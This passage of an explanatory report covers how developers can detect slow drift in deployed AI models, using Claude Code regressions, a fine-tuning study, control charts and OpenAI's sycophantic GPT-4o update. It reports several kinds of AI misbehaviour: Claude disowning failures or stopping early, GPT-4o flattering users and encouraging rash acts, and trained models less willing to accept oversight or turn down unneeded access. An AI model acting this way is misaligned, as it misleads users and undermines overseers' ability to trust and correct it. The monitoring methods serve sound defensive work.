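A small share of total traffic can make up most of one person's use. Anthropic described the resumed sessions as a corner case, but Willison (2026) had 11 such sessions open when writing *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* and estimated spending more time in old sessions than in new ones. To a user like that, the product was broken, while a colleague who started a new session for each task would not have noticed this bug.

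Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that run Claude, which overlapped in August and September 2025. The first sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong kind of server. From 5 August, it affected 0.8% of those requests. A routine change on 29 August caused more requests to be misrouted, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in that period had at least one message misrouted, and once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, their next one was likely to go there too. The fault affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and almost none on Google's.

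Anthropic's tests missed those faults too, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The company promised more sensitive tests and continuous testing of the live product. The 2026 faults were in a different layer of the software, but they came within seven months, which suggests that better general tests are not enough when a fault affects only some sessions.

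### What users found in their own logs

Before Anthropic published its explanation, its executives gave a more reassuring one. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that they attributed the problems to changes made to reduce delays and token use, and said the public list of updates had announced those changes. Some customers felt that Anthropic was blaming them, and several said they had cancelled their subscriptions.

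Claude Code stores its session logs on users' own computers, so users could examine many sessions together instead of reading single transcripts. For *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, the developer benvanik (2026) pooled 6,852 session files from four projects, covering 30 January to 1 April, and had Claude analyse them. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports that Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD, took the complaint and its figures to Anthropic on GitHub, where programmers share code and report bugs.

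| | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool uses | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

Editing a file without reading it first is sometimes reasonable, so one such edit in one session proves little. The rise in such edits from one in sixteen to one in three is much stronger evidence that Claude had begun to work differently for this user.

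The cause is harder to establish. Files read per edit had fallen from 6.3 to about 3 at least a week before Anthropic lowered the default effort on 4 March. The logs end on 1 April, so they cover only a few days of the deletion bug and none of the period after the instruction to write less was added. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concludes that the symptoms in the logs align closely with Anthropic's three causes, but the dates support that for the lower default effort at most.

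Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, replying online as bcherny, said that on 9 February, when Opus 4.6 launched, Claude Code began letting the model decide how long to reason. This earlier change fits the timing better, though Anthropic's later account does not list it as a fault. Cherny also corrected one of benvanik's main inferences, which linked the decline to an update that removed Claude's reasoning from the logs. He said that update changed only what users could see.

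The user's work also changed. benvanik ran one to three sessions at a time in February and ten or more in early March, across more projects. The percentages in the table imply about 1,200 edits in the first period and 15,000 in the third. If the newer tasks needed less reading, the ratio would have fallen even if Claude had not changed. The analysis gives one ratio for all the projects together, so nobody can tell how much of the fall came from the mix of tasks and how much from Claude's behaviour.

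Its most striking figure is weaker evidence than it looks. A script that caught Claude trying to stop early or disown a failure went off 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before. But benvanik wrote the script in response to those incidents and added each trigger phrase after Claude had used it, so the earlier zero may only mean that nobody was counting yet.

### An overall score that missed two traits

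Averaging over traits can hide a change, just as averaging over users can. Kaplan's instrument for measuring drift, published in October 2026, was designed to report the smallest change it can detect. An early trial shows that a single score can conceal a change in one trait.

Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 6,000 subtly harmful answers to medical questions and compared it with a copy trained on correct answers to the same questions. The early trial covered seven traits. Averaged over all seven, the harmful training lowered the share of acceptable answers by 2.6 percentage points. The uncertainty range ran from a fall of 8.2 points to a rise of 2.4, so the average showed no clear change. But the share fell by about 18 points on questions about self-interest, such as whether the model would turn down access that its task did not need. It also fell by about 16 points on questions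 about accepting human oversight, though that result was borderline.

The two largest of seven measured changes will usually look larger than they really are, because chance is part of why they came out largest. Kaplan therefore wrote new questions for both traits before running the main experiments. On the new questions, self-interest still fell, but by 12 points instead of 18. The fall on oversight was under 3 points and too uncertain to rely on, at least when the model reasoned before answering.

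In the main experiments, the instrument had 30 questions for each of these two traits, with every question worded six ways. It also had 35 requests for harmful help, taken from a standard test. Another AI model graded the answers. In the null test on self-interest, 2 of 40 comparisons of a model with itself wrongly showed a change, as a 5% error rate predicts.

The smallest change the instrument could detect with 80% power was about 3 points on self-interest when Qwen reasoned before answering, because Qwen then gave the acceptable answer about 95% of the time and its results varied little. The smallest detectable change was 6.5 to 8 points with reasoning switched off, and 8 to 11 for Llama 3.1 8B, a second small model. For the harmful requests, it was 11 to 23. Halving any of these figures takes four times as many questions. A better grader would hardly help, since the grader caused only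 2% to 16% of the variation and most of the rest came from randomness in the models' answers.

Reasoning can hide this kind of damage, as described earlier. These are the changes in self-interest, in percentage points, with Qwen's reasoning on and off, compared with training on correct answers only:

| Harmful share of training | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
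| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

With a harmful share of 75%, a tester who left reasoning on would have passed a model that was 30 points worse without it. In a separate run at the same share, the drop was 21 points with no reasoning but only 5 points after 256 tokens of it, or a few sentences. The model's written reasoning was acceptable about as often as its answers were, so the model was apparently not disguising bad intentions. Measurements of its internal activity also moved steadily as the harmful share rose, so the training had changed the model even where its answers looked the same.

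The cause is still unclear. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers when it doesn't reason first. Reasoning may also give the developer's original safety training more influence over the answer.

A deployment's overall score can combine sessions with and without reasoning. If 5% of sessions ran without it, the model trained on 75% harmful answers would score about 2.7 points lower overall, just under the 3.2 points that Kaplan's test could reliably detect for that comparison with reasoning on. But the operators who had turned reasoning off would be using a much worse model.

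The experiments used only two small models, and Kaplan deliberately induced the drift with far more harmful data than a developer would knowingly use. They did not test any commercial provider's updates. The questions also scored 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like a test, so they could miss a model that behaved well only when it recognised a test. It is unknown whether reasoning conceals as much in larger models.

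### The cost of measuring every slice

A developer could respond by tracking every slice and every trait separately. That would have exposed the broken language, the worsening advice and the fall in self-interest, but it requires far more data. Detecting a doubling from 2 per 100,000 takes 1.2 million sessions per slice in each period. In a deployment with 70 million sessions a week, a slice with 2% of the traffic supplies 1.4 million, which is just enough to compare one week with the next. A slice with 0.1% supplies 70,000 and would need 17 weeks for each period, by which time the change could be months old.

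Combining attributes also multiplies the number of slices. Twenty languages, ten topics, five products and four models make 4,000 combinations. At 2 cases per 100,000 sessions, the average combination would have one case about every three weeks.

More comparisons also produce more false alarms. If a developer tests 100 unchanged slices every week and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, about five will appear to have changed each week. Staff who investigate that many false alarms may stop taking new ones seriously. A stricter threshold removes most of the false alarms but increases the number of sessions needed to detect a real change.

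A developer also can't list every slice that matters in advance. Language and topic are easy to think of, but sessions resumed after more than an hour became an obvious choice only after Anthropic had found the bug.

It is more practical to compare users who have received a change with users who haven't. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on every edit to Claude Code's system prompt, and to introduce changes gradually when they might make the model less capable. If a developer first gives a change to a random half of users, both halves have about the same mix of languages, topics and habits, so any difference between them that is too large to be chance must come from the change. This comparison needs only two groups, however varied the traffic is, but harm confined to a small part of the traffic would still be diluted in each half's average. The comparison also can't reveal drift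 caused by the users, because that would raise the rate of harm in both halves.

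## Why slow change escapes alarms

A developer that counts the right behaviour in the right slices must still decide when a change in the count is large enough to investigate. Counts vary from week to week and staff cannot investigate every change, so they need an *alarm rule* that compares each new count with an earlier level. If the earlier level is only a week or two old, a slow rise may never produce an unusual difference.

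Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that developers should check whether a deployed system's behaviour has changed, as well as whether a given answer is good. Most of the methods for detecting such changes come from factories and hospitals, which have checked their own work this way for decades, but applying them to AI systems is much newer. Rao and colleagues list detecting drift among the challenges of monitoring AI systems, and treat how often to check as an open question.

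### Three alarm rules

The simplest rule compares this week's count with last week's. It raises an alarm if the difference is larger than chance would normally produce.

A *Shewhart chart*, which the engineer Walter Shewhart devised for factories in the 1920s, compares every count with a fixed baseline. The developer measures the average count μ over a normal period, estimates the standard deviation σ of the count's chance variation, and draws a limit at μ + 3σ. *Shewhart's Forgotten Lessons*, an article on medical uses of the chart, says its purpose is to separate common-cause variation, which is part of any stable process, from special-cause variation, which calls for an investigation. In its basic form, the chart tests each week's count separately, so ten counts in a row just under the limit raise no alarm.

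A *CUSUM* (short for cumulative sum) adds up small excesses over many weeks. Each week, the developer does the following:

1. Subtract the baseline μ from this week's count xₜ.
2. Subtract a small allowance k.
3. Add the result to last week's total, Sₜ₋₁.
4. If the new total is negative, set it to zero.
5. Raise an alarm if the total is above a threshold h.

As a formula, this is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k), with an alarm when Sₜ > h

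The allowance, k, pulls the total back towards zero as long as nothing has changed. According to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, the best value of k is half the shift the user wants to detect. The floor at zero stops good weeks from offsetting later bad ones in advance. *Debate: what is the best method to monitor surgical performance?* explains that this lets the chart respond quickly when a surgeon's results get worse after a good run.

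### The three rules on the same slow rise

Suppose a bad behaviour grows from 2 to 20 per 100,000 sessions over 20 weeks, as in the deployment above, and the developer runs the imperfect grader described earlier (90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-positive rate) on 1 million randomly chosen sessions a week. The expected number of weekly flags rises from about 1,018 to 1,180 over that period, while each week's count varies randomly by about 32, roughly the square root of the count.

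The difference between two weekly counts has a standard deviation of about 45, larger than that of either count, so a three-sigma limit for the weekly comparison is 135 flags. The Shewhart limit is 1,018 + 96, or about 1,114 flags. Setting the CUSUM's k to 16 and h to 160 tunes it to a shift of 32 flags, which corresponds to the true rate rising from 2 to about 5.6 per 100,000.

| Week | Expected flags | Change from last week | Excess over baseline | CUSUM total |
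|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,018 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1,036 | 4 | 18 | 2 |
| 10 | 1,057 | 6 | 39 | 59 |
| 12 | 1,072 | 8 | 54 | 126 |
| 13 | 1,080 | 9 | 62 | 173 (alarm) |
| 16 | 1,113 | 12 | 95 | 375 |
| 17 | 1,127 | 14 | 109 (alarm) | 469 |
| 20 | 1,180 | 20 | 162 | 850 |

If every count matched its expected value, the CUSUM would raise an alarm in week 13 and the Shewhart chart in week 17. The week 16 count would fall less than one flag short of the Shewhart limit. The weekly comparison would never raise an alarm, because its largest difference would be 20 flags, less than half of what chance alone typically produces.

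Real counts scatter around these values, and a single high count can cross the Shewhart chart's limit, so the chart tends to raise its alarm earlier than the table suggests. The Shewhart chart has an even chance of an alarm by about week 14 and a 95% chance by week 17. The CUSUM has an even chance by about week 12 and usually raises its alarm between weeks 9 and 14, so its typical lead is closer to two weeks than four. Those two weeks still matter, because weeks 13 and 14 contain about 13,000 cases across the deployment's 70 million weekly sessions. The weekly comparison has about a 6% chance of an alarm during the 20 weeks, compared with about 3% if the rate had stayed flat.

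Grading more sessions does little to improve the weekly comparison. If the developer graded all 70 million sessions, the expected count would cross the Shewhart limit in week 5, but the weekly comparison would not raise an alarm until week 19.

The CUSUM is slower than the other two rules when a change is sudden. If one update raised the expected count from 1,018 to 1,180 overnight, the other two would raise an alarm in the first week, while the CUSUM total would reach only 146 and would not trigger one until the second. A developer can run a CUSUM and a Shewhart chart together, but this produces somewhat more false alarms.

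### Baselines that move with the data

Comparing each week with last week is the extreme case of a moving baseline. A longer average seems safer, but it has the same weakness. Suppose a count rises by b flags every week, and the developer compares it with the average of the previous w weeks. The gap between them is

b × (w + 1) / 2

The gap between a steadily rising count and its moving average depends on how fast the count rises and how many weeks the average covers, not on how long the rise has lasted. If a count rises by 8 flags a week, it will be 44 above the average of the previous ten weeks. The gap will still be 44 after a year, when the count will have risen by more than 400, or about 40%.

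In the worked example, the weekly number of flags rises at an increasing rate, so the gap between each week's count and the average of the previous ten weeks grows, but slowly. In week 20, the expected count is 79 flags above that average. This is 2.2 times the standard deviation of the difference, so a three-sigma rule would not trigger an alarm.

A developer can also move the baseline without meaning to. Suppose it releases an update every five weeks and restarts its CUSUM each time, using the first week after the release as the new baseline. The total returns to zero in weeks 5, 10 and 15. If every week matches its expected value, the total never exceeds 142 and the whole tenfold rise triggers no alarm. Each release is only slightly worse than the one before, so staff may see no reason to object to any of them.

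In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated groups of AI agents that learn from one another. A control chart with a fixed baseline kept raising alarms as the agents learned, although nothing was wrong. A chart with a moving baseline avoided those false alarms but missed an agent that turned bad slowly enough. They conjecture, but have not proved, that every monitor faces this trade-off.

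One partial remedy is to keep the old rates but adjust the expected count for known changes in traffic. Hospitals do this with a *risk-adjusted CUSUM*, which uses each patient's expected chance of death, so the death of someone who was likely to survive adds more to the total than the death of someone who was gravely ill. A developer could calculate how many flags this week's mix of topics would produce at last year's rates. This removes the alarms that a growing topic causes, but the developer may want those alarms if the topic is one where people get hurt.

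Even a fixed baseline has to be measured accurately. In the worked example, an average of only four weeks is typically off by about 16 flags. If it is 16 too low, it cancels the allowance k, and the CUSUM raises a false alarm every 38 weeks on average instead of every 18 years. A year of baseline data reduces the typical error to about 4 flags. A new product doesn't have a year of data, and if its rate was already rising in the first weeks, the baseline will include part of the rise.

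### Delay, false alarms and thousands of counts

Statisticians describe an alarm rule by its *average run length*, the expected number of observations before it signals. As SAS, a maker of statistical software, puts it in its documentation, this should be long while the process is on target and short after a shift. The user sets the balance mainly through the threshold. These are approximate figures for the CUSUM in the worked example:

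| Threshold h | Average time to a false alarm | Alarm on expected values |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 70 weeks | week 11 |
| 120 | 5 years | week 12 |
| 160 | 18 years | week 13 |
| 240 | 230 years | week 15 |
| 330 | 3,900 years | week 16 |

Raising the threshold is worthwhile because false alarms, which need a long run of bad luck, become exponentially less likely, while a real and growing excess still crosses the higher threshold within a few weeks.

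The figures in the middle column are optimistic because they assume that, without drift, the count varies only by chance. School holidays, news events and new features also move it. Statisticians call this extra variation *overdispersion*. If ordinary weekly variation were 64 flags instead of 32, the CUSUM with a threshold of 160 would raise a false alarm about every six months. Spiegelhalter and Grigg (2011), in *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, allow for overdispersion when they put hospital measurements on a common scale. A developer has to estimate it from past weeks, and allowing for it widens the limits, which delays every alarm.

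Watching many counts makes slow change even harder to catch. A developer with 4,000 slices, each the same size as the example and with a threshold of 160, would get about four false alarms a week. To cut that to one a year, the developer would have to raise the threshold to about 330, which would delay the alarm in the example from week 13 to week 16. Real slices have far fewer than a million graded sessions, so the delay would be longer.

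Monitoring without slices would be worse. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested alarm rules on a mild fault that affected only one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the fault at any of the three sampling budgets tested, while separate monitors for each topic did.

English hospitals show that watching many counts can be practical. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* describes a system at Imperial College London that has used CUSUM charts since 2007 to track deaths from 122 diagnoses and procedures at every non-specialist acute hospital trust in England. People assess each alert before sending it to the hospital. Soon after the system began, its alerts were critical in starting the investigation of Stafford Hospital, which uncovered severe failings in emergency care.

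### Tests that stay valid under constant checking

An ordinary statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate keeps that rate only if the analyst tests the data once, at a time chosen in advance. Someone who tests each new week's data separately for a year has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm. If they instead add each week's data to the earlier data and test the total, the tests overlap and the chance grows more slowly. It is about 14% after five tests, and with unlimited tests a false alarm is eventually certain. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* credits McPherson with a brief, clear account of the problem for doctors, who were checking the results of clinical trials before the trials had finished.

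In 1945, Abraham Wald published a solution to one version of the problem, the *sequential probability ratio test*. It compares two specific hypotheses, such as a rate of 2 per 100,000 and a rate of 4 per 100,000. After each observation, the analyst calculates how many times more likely all the data so far would be under the second hypothesis than under the first. The analyst accepts the second hypothesis if this ratio rises above an upper limit, and the first if it falls below a lower limit. With limits of 99 and 1/99, the chance of accepting the wrong hypothesis is about 1%, whichever one is true, even though the analyst checks after every observation.

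Wald's test needs two changes before it suits a deployment. It ends once the data sufficiently favor the hypothesis that nothing is wrong, which would happen early in a slow rise. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) built from the same likelihood ratios avoids this, because in effect it restarts the test whenever its total falls to zero. Wald's test also requires the probabilities of the data under each hypothesis, which developers rarely know for a live product.

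A *confidence sequence* avoids that second requirement. It is a range for an unknown rate that the analyst recalculates after every observation. The method guarantees that, say, 95% of such sequences contain the true rate at every moment. The range is wider than an ordinary confidence interval, whose guarantee covers only one chosen time.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) uses confidence sequences to build an alarm for machine-learning models. Before deployment, the developer calculates an upper bound on the model's error rate and adds a tolerance for changes too small to matter. The alarm goes off when the lower bound on the live error rate exceeds that sum. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, however often anyone checks, even if the live data keep changing. In a simulation where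 the mix of cases shifted every 200 observations, the test consistently detected the harm.

The method has two drawbacks for detecting slow changes in rare behaviour. First, Podkopaev and Ramdas mostly set the tolerance at 5 or 10 percentage points, but a rise from 2 to 20 per 100,000 is only 0.018 points. A developer would have to use their alternative version, which sets the tolerance as a proportion of the old rate. Second, when data drift, the test tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, so low error rates in the early weeks pull down the average and mask a later rise. In the worked example, the average over weeks 0 to 20 is only 8 per 100,000, although the current rate has reached 20. Starting a fresh test at regular intervals reduces this problem, but the guarantee is then a long average time before a false alarm, rather than a small chance of ever raising one.

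### Trials on language models

Li's study shows how badly an ordinary test can do on a stream of AI grades. It monitored the gap between an AI grader's scores and human scores on a fixed set of 200 items. Because the product being graded cannot affect those items, a change in the gap must come from the grader. Li compared three alarm rules on streams of 1,200 items from each of two collections, one of assistant replies and one of summaries:

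| Alarm rule | False alarms, no change (replies / summaries) | Detected a slightly more lenient grader (replies / summaries) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test, repeated at every new score | 75% / 67% | 73% for replies |
| Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM | 8% / 3% | 8% / 40% |
| Betting test | 3% / 3% | 97% / 83% |

Li calls the first rule the industry default. Its detection rate means little, since it raised alarms about as often when nothing had changed.

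The *betting test* works like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets, before each new score, that the scores have shifted. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, so raising an alarm at 20 units keeps the chance of ever having a false alarm to at most that level. Li uses a higher threshold because several such bets run at once. The test detected the lenient grader about 500 items after the change, and it used no separate data to set its threshold.

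Developers also have to choose in advance what to measure. A measure designed to detect one kind of change may miss all others, and broadening it to cover more kinds means detecting each one later. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that adapts as data arrive. Before each new text or image, the software uses past data to guess what has changed and bets on that guess. On three real data sets, including one from an AI system that writes up medical appointments, this method detected changes faster than fixed measures with the same rate of false alarms.

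Zhou and colleagues' method adapts without absorbing a slow change into its baseline. It keeps updating its estimate of what has changed, but it compares every new item with the same calibration sample from before the change. In their tests, as few as 30 items were enough to keep false alarms under control.

Alarms within a single conversation can miss even a large decline. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) gave three models 100-turn tasks, such as tracking stock in several warehouses. Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even in the conversations meant to provide a stable baseline. The replies remained consistent and coherent, so measures of those qualities gave no reliable warning.

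Şenol then simulated conversations in which accuracy held at 80% until a sudden drop partway through. With one conversation, the smallest drop the alarms reliably caught was about 50 percentage points. Pooling 18 conversations reduced that to 10 points.

These trials don't show how well the methods would catch a rise that takes months. Li introduced each change at a single point in the stream, and Zhou and colleagues' theory assumes one abrupt change. A betting test with a fixed baseline should accumulate evidence of a slow rise much as a CUSUM does, but how quickly it would detect one in real traffic is unknown.

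### Harold Shipman

The British family doctor Harold Shipman murdered patients for more than two decades. A public inquiry identified 215 confirmed and 45 probable victims, most of them older women. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) describes an 81-year-old woman with a bad chest whom Shipman visited at home in the cold January of 1986. Relatives found her dead on the sofa. It took 16 years for anyone to conclude that Shipman had killed her, almost certainly with an injection of diamorphine.

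Her death looked natural, as did most of the others, and Shipman signed the certificates. A colleague who reviewed one certificate would have read about an elderly patient with a plausible illness. The pattern was visible in the total number of certificates. In 2001, Richard Baker compared the number Shipman had signed for people who died at home or in his practice with the number that other local doctors' records would predict. By 1998, the excess among patients aged 65 or over was 175 women and 49 men. The inquiry later examined individual cases and confirmed almost exactly the same number of victims in that age group.

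Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, calculated when a cumulative test could have raised an alarm. A test for deaths at twice the expected rate keeps a running total, adding 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) for each actual death and subtracting 1 for each expected death. If patients die at the expected rate, the total falls. If they die at twice that rate, it rises by about 0.39 per expected death and reaches 4.6, the logarithm of Wald's limit of 99, after about 12 expected deaths and 24 actual ones.

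With reasonable limits, monitoring could have raised the alarm about Shipman in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the source of the data and on whom he was compared with. He was arrested in 1998, and most of the murders took place after 1985. Ritchie, reviewing a later book by Spiegelhalter, reports that the alarm could have come even earlier, in 1984, and saved 175 lives.

The spread of dates supports the objection that the baseline was chosen with hindsight. Counting deaths at home or in the practice makes the excess stand out because that is where Shipman killed people. An analyst in 1985 who didn't suspect murder could just as reasonably have counted all deaths, or compared him with doctors elsewhere, and waited another 12 years for an alarm. Spiegelhalter and Best say he could have been detected only in theory, because nobody had data on the death rates of individual doctors' patients. According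 to the Health Foundation, a British charity, the inquiry's fifth report found that local health organisations had no monitoring systems that might have detected such conduct.

A fairer test applies one rule to many doctors without knowing which is guilty. A team at Imperial College did this for the inquiry, using data on 1,009 family doctors from 1993 to 1999. Death rates varied more than thirtyfold between doctors even after adjustment for patients' ages, so the team widened its limits to allow for differences it could not measure. Twelve doctors, including Shipman, crossed the alarm threshold. The other eleven had many patients in care homes, which probably explained their figures. At that rate, monitoring all 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales would have flagged about 300 innocent ones. Spiegelhalter and Best conclude that such alarms should start a cautious investigation and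 not count as accusations.

An AI developer is better placed than the health service was. It already holds records of most sessions, and investigating a false alarm takes staff time but doesn't threaten an innocent doctor's career. It can also answer the objection about hindsight by choosing its baseline and threshold before looking at the data. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, did this for newborns in poor condition five minutes after birth. Their baseline was births from 2001 to 2004. They designed the chart to detect a 50% rise in the odds, then applied it to births in 2005.

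## Behaviour that nobody counts and signals that mislead

An alarm rule needs a count, and somebody has to decide what to count. In the worked example, the developer had already built a grader for one fault, bad advice about medicines. If nobody has named a behaviour, a developer can grade every session and still not notice that the behaviour is becoming more common.

Developers can track some signals without first choosing a behaviour to look for, such as how often users give a thumbs up, how often they come back, and how fluent and consistent the replies are. These signals reveal many faults, because people dislike wrong answers and broken code. They work badly for behaviour that users enjoy and for errors in confident, well-organised prose. In those cases the signals may stay flat or improve while the behaviour gets worse.

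### Approval that rises with the fault

Suppose users rate 100,000 replies, and 2,000 of them respond to someone who has proposed something rash, such as quitting a job in anger. The model used to endorse 10% of these plans, and after an update it endorses 50%. Users give a thumbs up to 90% of endorsements but only 60% of cautions. They approve of 80% of all other replies, both before and after the update.

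| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rash plans endorsed | 200 | 1,000 |
| Approval of replies to rash plans | 63% | 75% |
| Approval of all replies | 79.7% | 79.9% |

The fault has become five times as common, yet overall approval has risen by about a quarter of a percentage point. With 100,000 ratings for each version, a difference this small could easily be chance. A developer comparing the two versions would correctly conclude that users like the new one at least as much as the old one.

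Real ratings can show this pattern too, since the disempowering conversations in Anthropic's study received more approval than average. Return visits are no better as a measure of harm, because people who find the model useful come back often, as do people who have stopped talking to anyone else.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn ChatGPT update is the best-documented case of approval misleading a developer. The update changed GPT-4o, which OpenAI had put into ChatGPT in May 2024 and had since given five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. For each update, OpenAI typically tests many small training changes separately, then combines them into one model and evaluates it.

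The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that the combination may have made the model sycophantic.

One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

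Changes that look harmless can combine this way. Suppose the rewards favour a frank reply over a flattering one by 0.20 points, and each of three changes reduces that margin by 0.08. Anyone who tests the changes one at a time will find the frank reply still ahead by 0.12. With all three in place, the flattering reply is ahead by 0.04, and training starts to push the model towards it.

The combined model generally did well in tests, including those of its behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work had not yet become part of the launch process.

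The A/B test was also a poor check on this change. It compared versions partly by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new reward had trained the model to earn good ratings. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, the principle that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target.

Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, they were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing. The company had to choose between the testers' unease and the good results, and it launched the model because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

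The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* relays a New York Times report of a clearer warning. According to the report, a version labelled "HH" did best in A/B tests because users returned more often, but the team responsible for the model's tone warned against releasing it because it was too sycophantic. If that is right, OpenAI's staff had already identified the fault but had no count of sycophantic responses to set against the test results.

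The rollout and the withdrawal took less than a week:

| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the model is not behaving as intended, and changes the system prompt late that night to limit the damage |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |

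The updated GPT‑4o flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI has not published how often the model gave sycophantic replies before and after the update, so outsiders cannot tell how large the change was.

OpenAI promised to add measures of sycophancy to its launch process and to let some users try new versions early. It also said problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality could now block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and the A/B results are good. In its first account, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

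### The same change, spread over a year

This change was abrupt, so it is not an example of drift. The quick withdrawal shows that a company can act within days when a model changes suddenly. Users could compare the new ChatGPT with the one they had used earlier that week.

The pre-release checks missed a change large enough for people to notice over a weekend, and a gradual change would be harder to catch. In the example of the rash plans, suppose the share that the model endorses rises from 10% to 50% over eight updates instead of one. Each update adds five percentage points, and approval rises by about 0.03 points in each A/B test. Testers who found the whole change slightly off would see even less evidence of it at each step, and users would see no sudden difference to complain about. A grader for sycophancy, run on the same kinds of conversation every month, could still detect the rise.

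A slow change gives the developer more time, and somebody may identify the fault in that time. This happened with the goblins, but only because one researcher was curious about them.

### Fluent replies and falling accuracy

Developers can also judge replies without a correct answer to compare them with, for example by checking whether the reasoning is coherent. Şenol tested whether such measures give any warning when a model starts getting things wrong. The test looked at changes within long sessions rather than drift across a deployment, but it is useful because Şenol knew the right answer at every turn.

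The tasks were the 100-turn conversations described earlier. In each turn, the user reported events, such as a delivery to a warehouse, and asked about the current state. A program kept an exact record and computed the right answer. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B each went through 30 conversations, covering budgets, stock, laboratory containers and project milestones. In the main condition, the model saw the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. In the other condition, it saw only the latest message and a correct summary of the current state.

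From turn 21 onwards, accuracy averaged between 65% and 71% with the correct summary and about 10% with the full history. Accuracy also collapsed in conversations that stayed easy throughout, so harder questions were not the cause. In those conversations, the models answered 82% to 86% of the later questions correctly with the summary and 10% to 14% with the full history.

Şenol then compared accuracy with three measures that a developer could calculate without knowing the answers. *Consistency* is how often repeated attempts at the same question give the same answer. *Coherence* is high when neighbouring steps of the reasoning don't contradict each other, and *stability* when repeated attempts use similar wording. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini, on a scale from 0 to 1:

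| | Start of conversation | End of conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Stability | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Stability rose while nearly all the accuracy disappeared. Consistency fell slowly overall, but it rose between turns 6 and 15 as accuracy halved.

This is probably because these measures compare the model's output only with itself. If the model miscounts the crates in a warehouse at turn 7, it may reason correctly from the wrong number at turn 8 and reach the same wrong total on every attempt. Its answers would then look more consistent to an observer.

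A second experiment used 48 arithmetic problems, each of which the user revealed in four to nine pieces. GPT-4o-mini solved 90% of them when its earlier replies were left out of the conversation and 69% when they were left in. For Mistral-7B the figures were 35% and 6%. Consistency, coherence and stability did not help predict which attempts would fail, although the sample was too small to rule out a weak connection.

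The models were not the strongest available, and the tasks had exact answers, unlike most conversations. A stronger model, Gemma 4 31B, did too well on the single questions that Şenol used to set the difficulty and did not take part in the long conversations, so the study does not show whether stronger models collapse in the same way. Measures of consistency and stability were complete only for GPT-4o-mini. Şenol did not test *semantic entropy*, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, or compare the model's answer with one it gives in a fresh session. The comparison seems more promising because a fresh session would not contain the earlier mistake.

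### Grouping conversations to find the unexpected

Another approach is to look for patterns in real conversations without deciding beforehand what they should be. Anthropic built a system called Clio for this, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe. It works in four main steps:

1. A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done, and leaves out private details.
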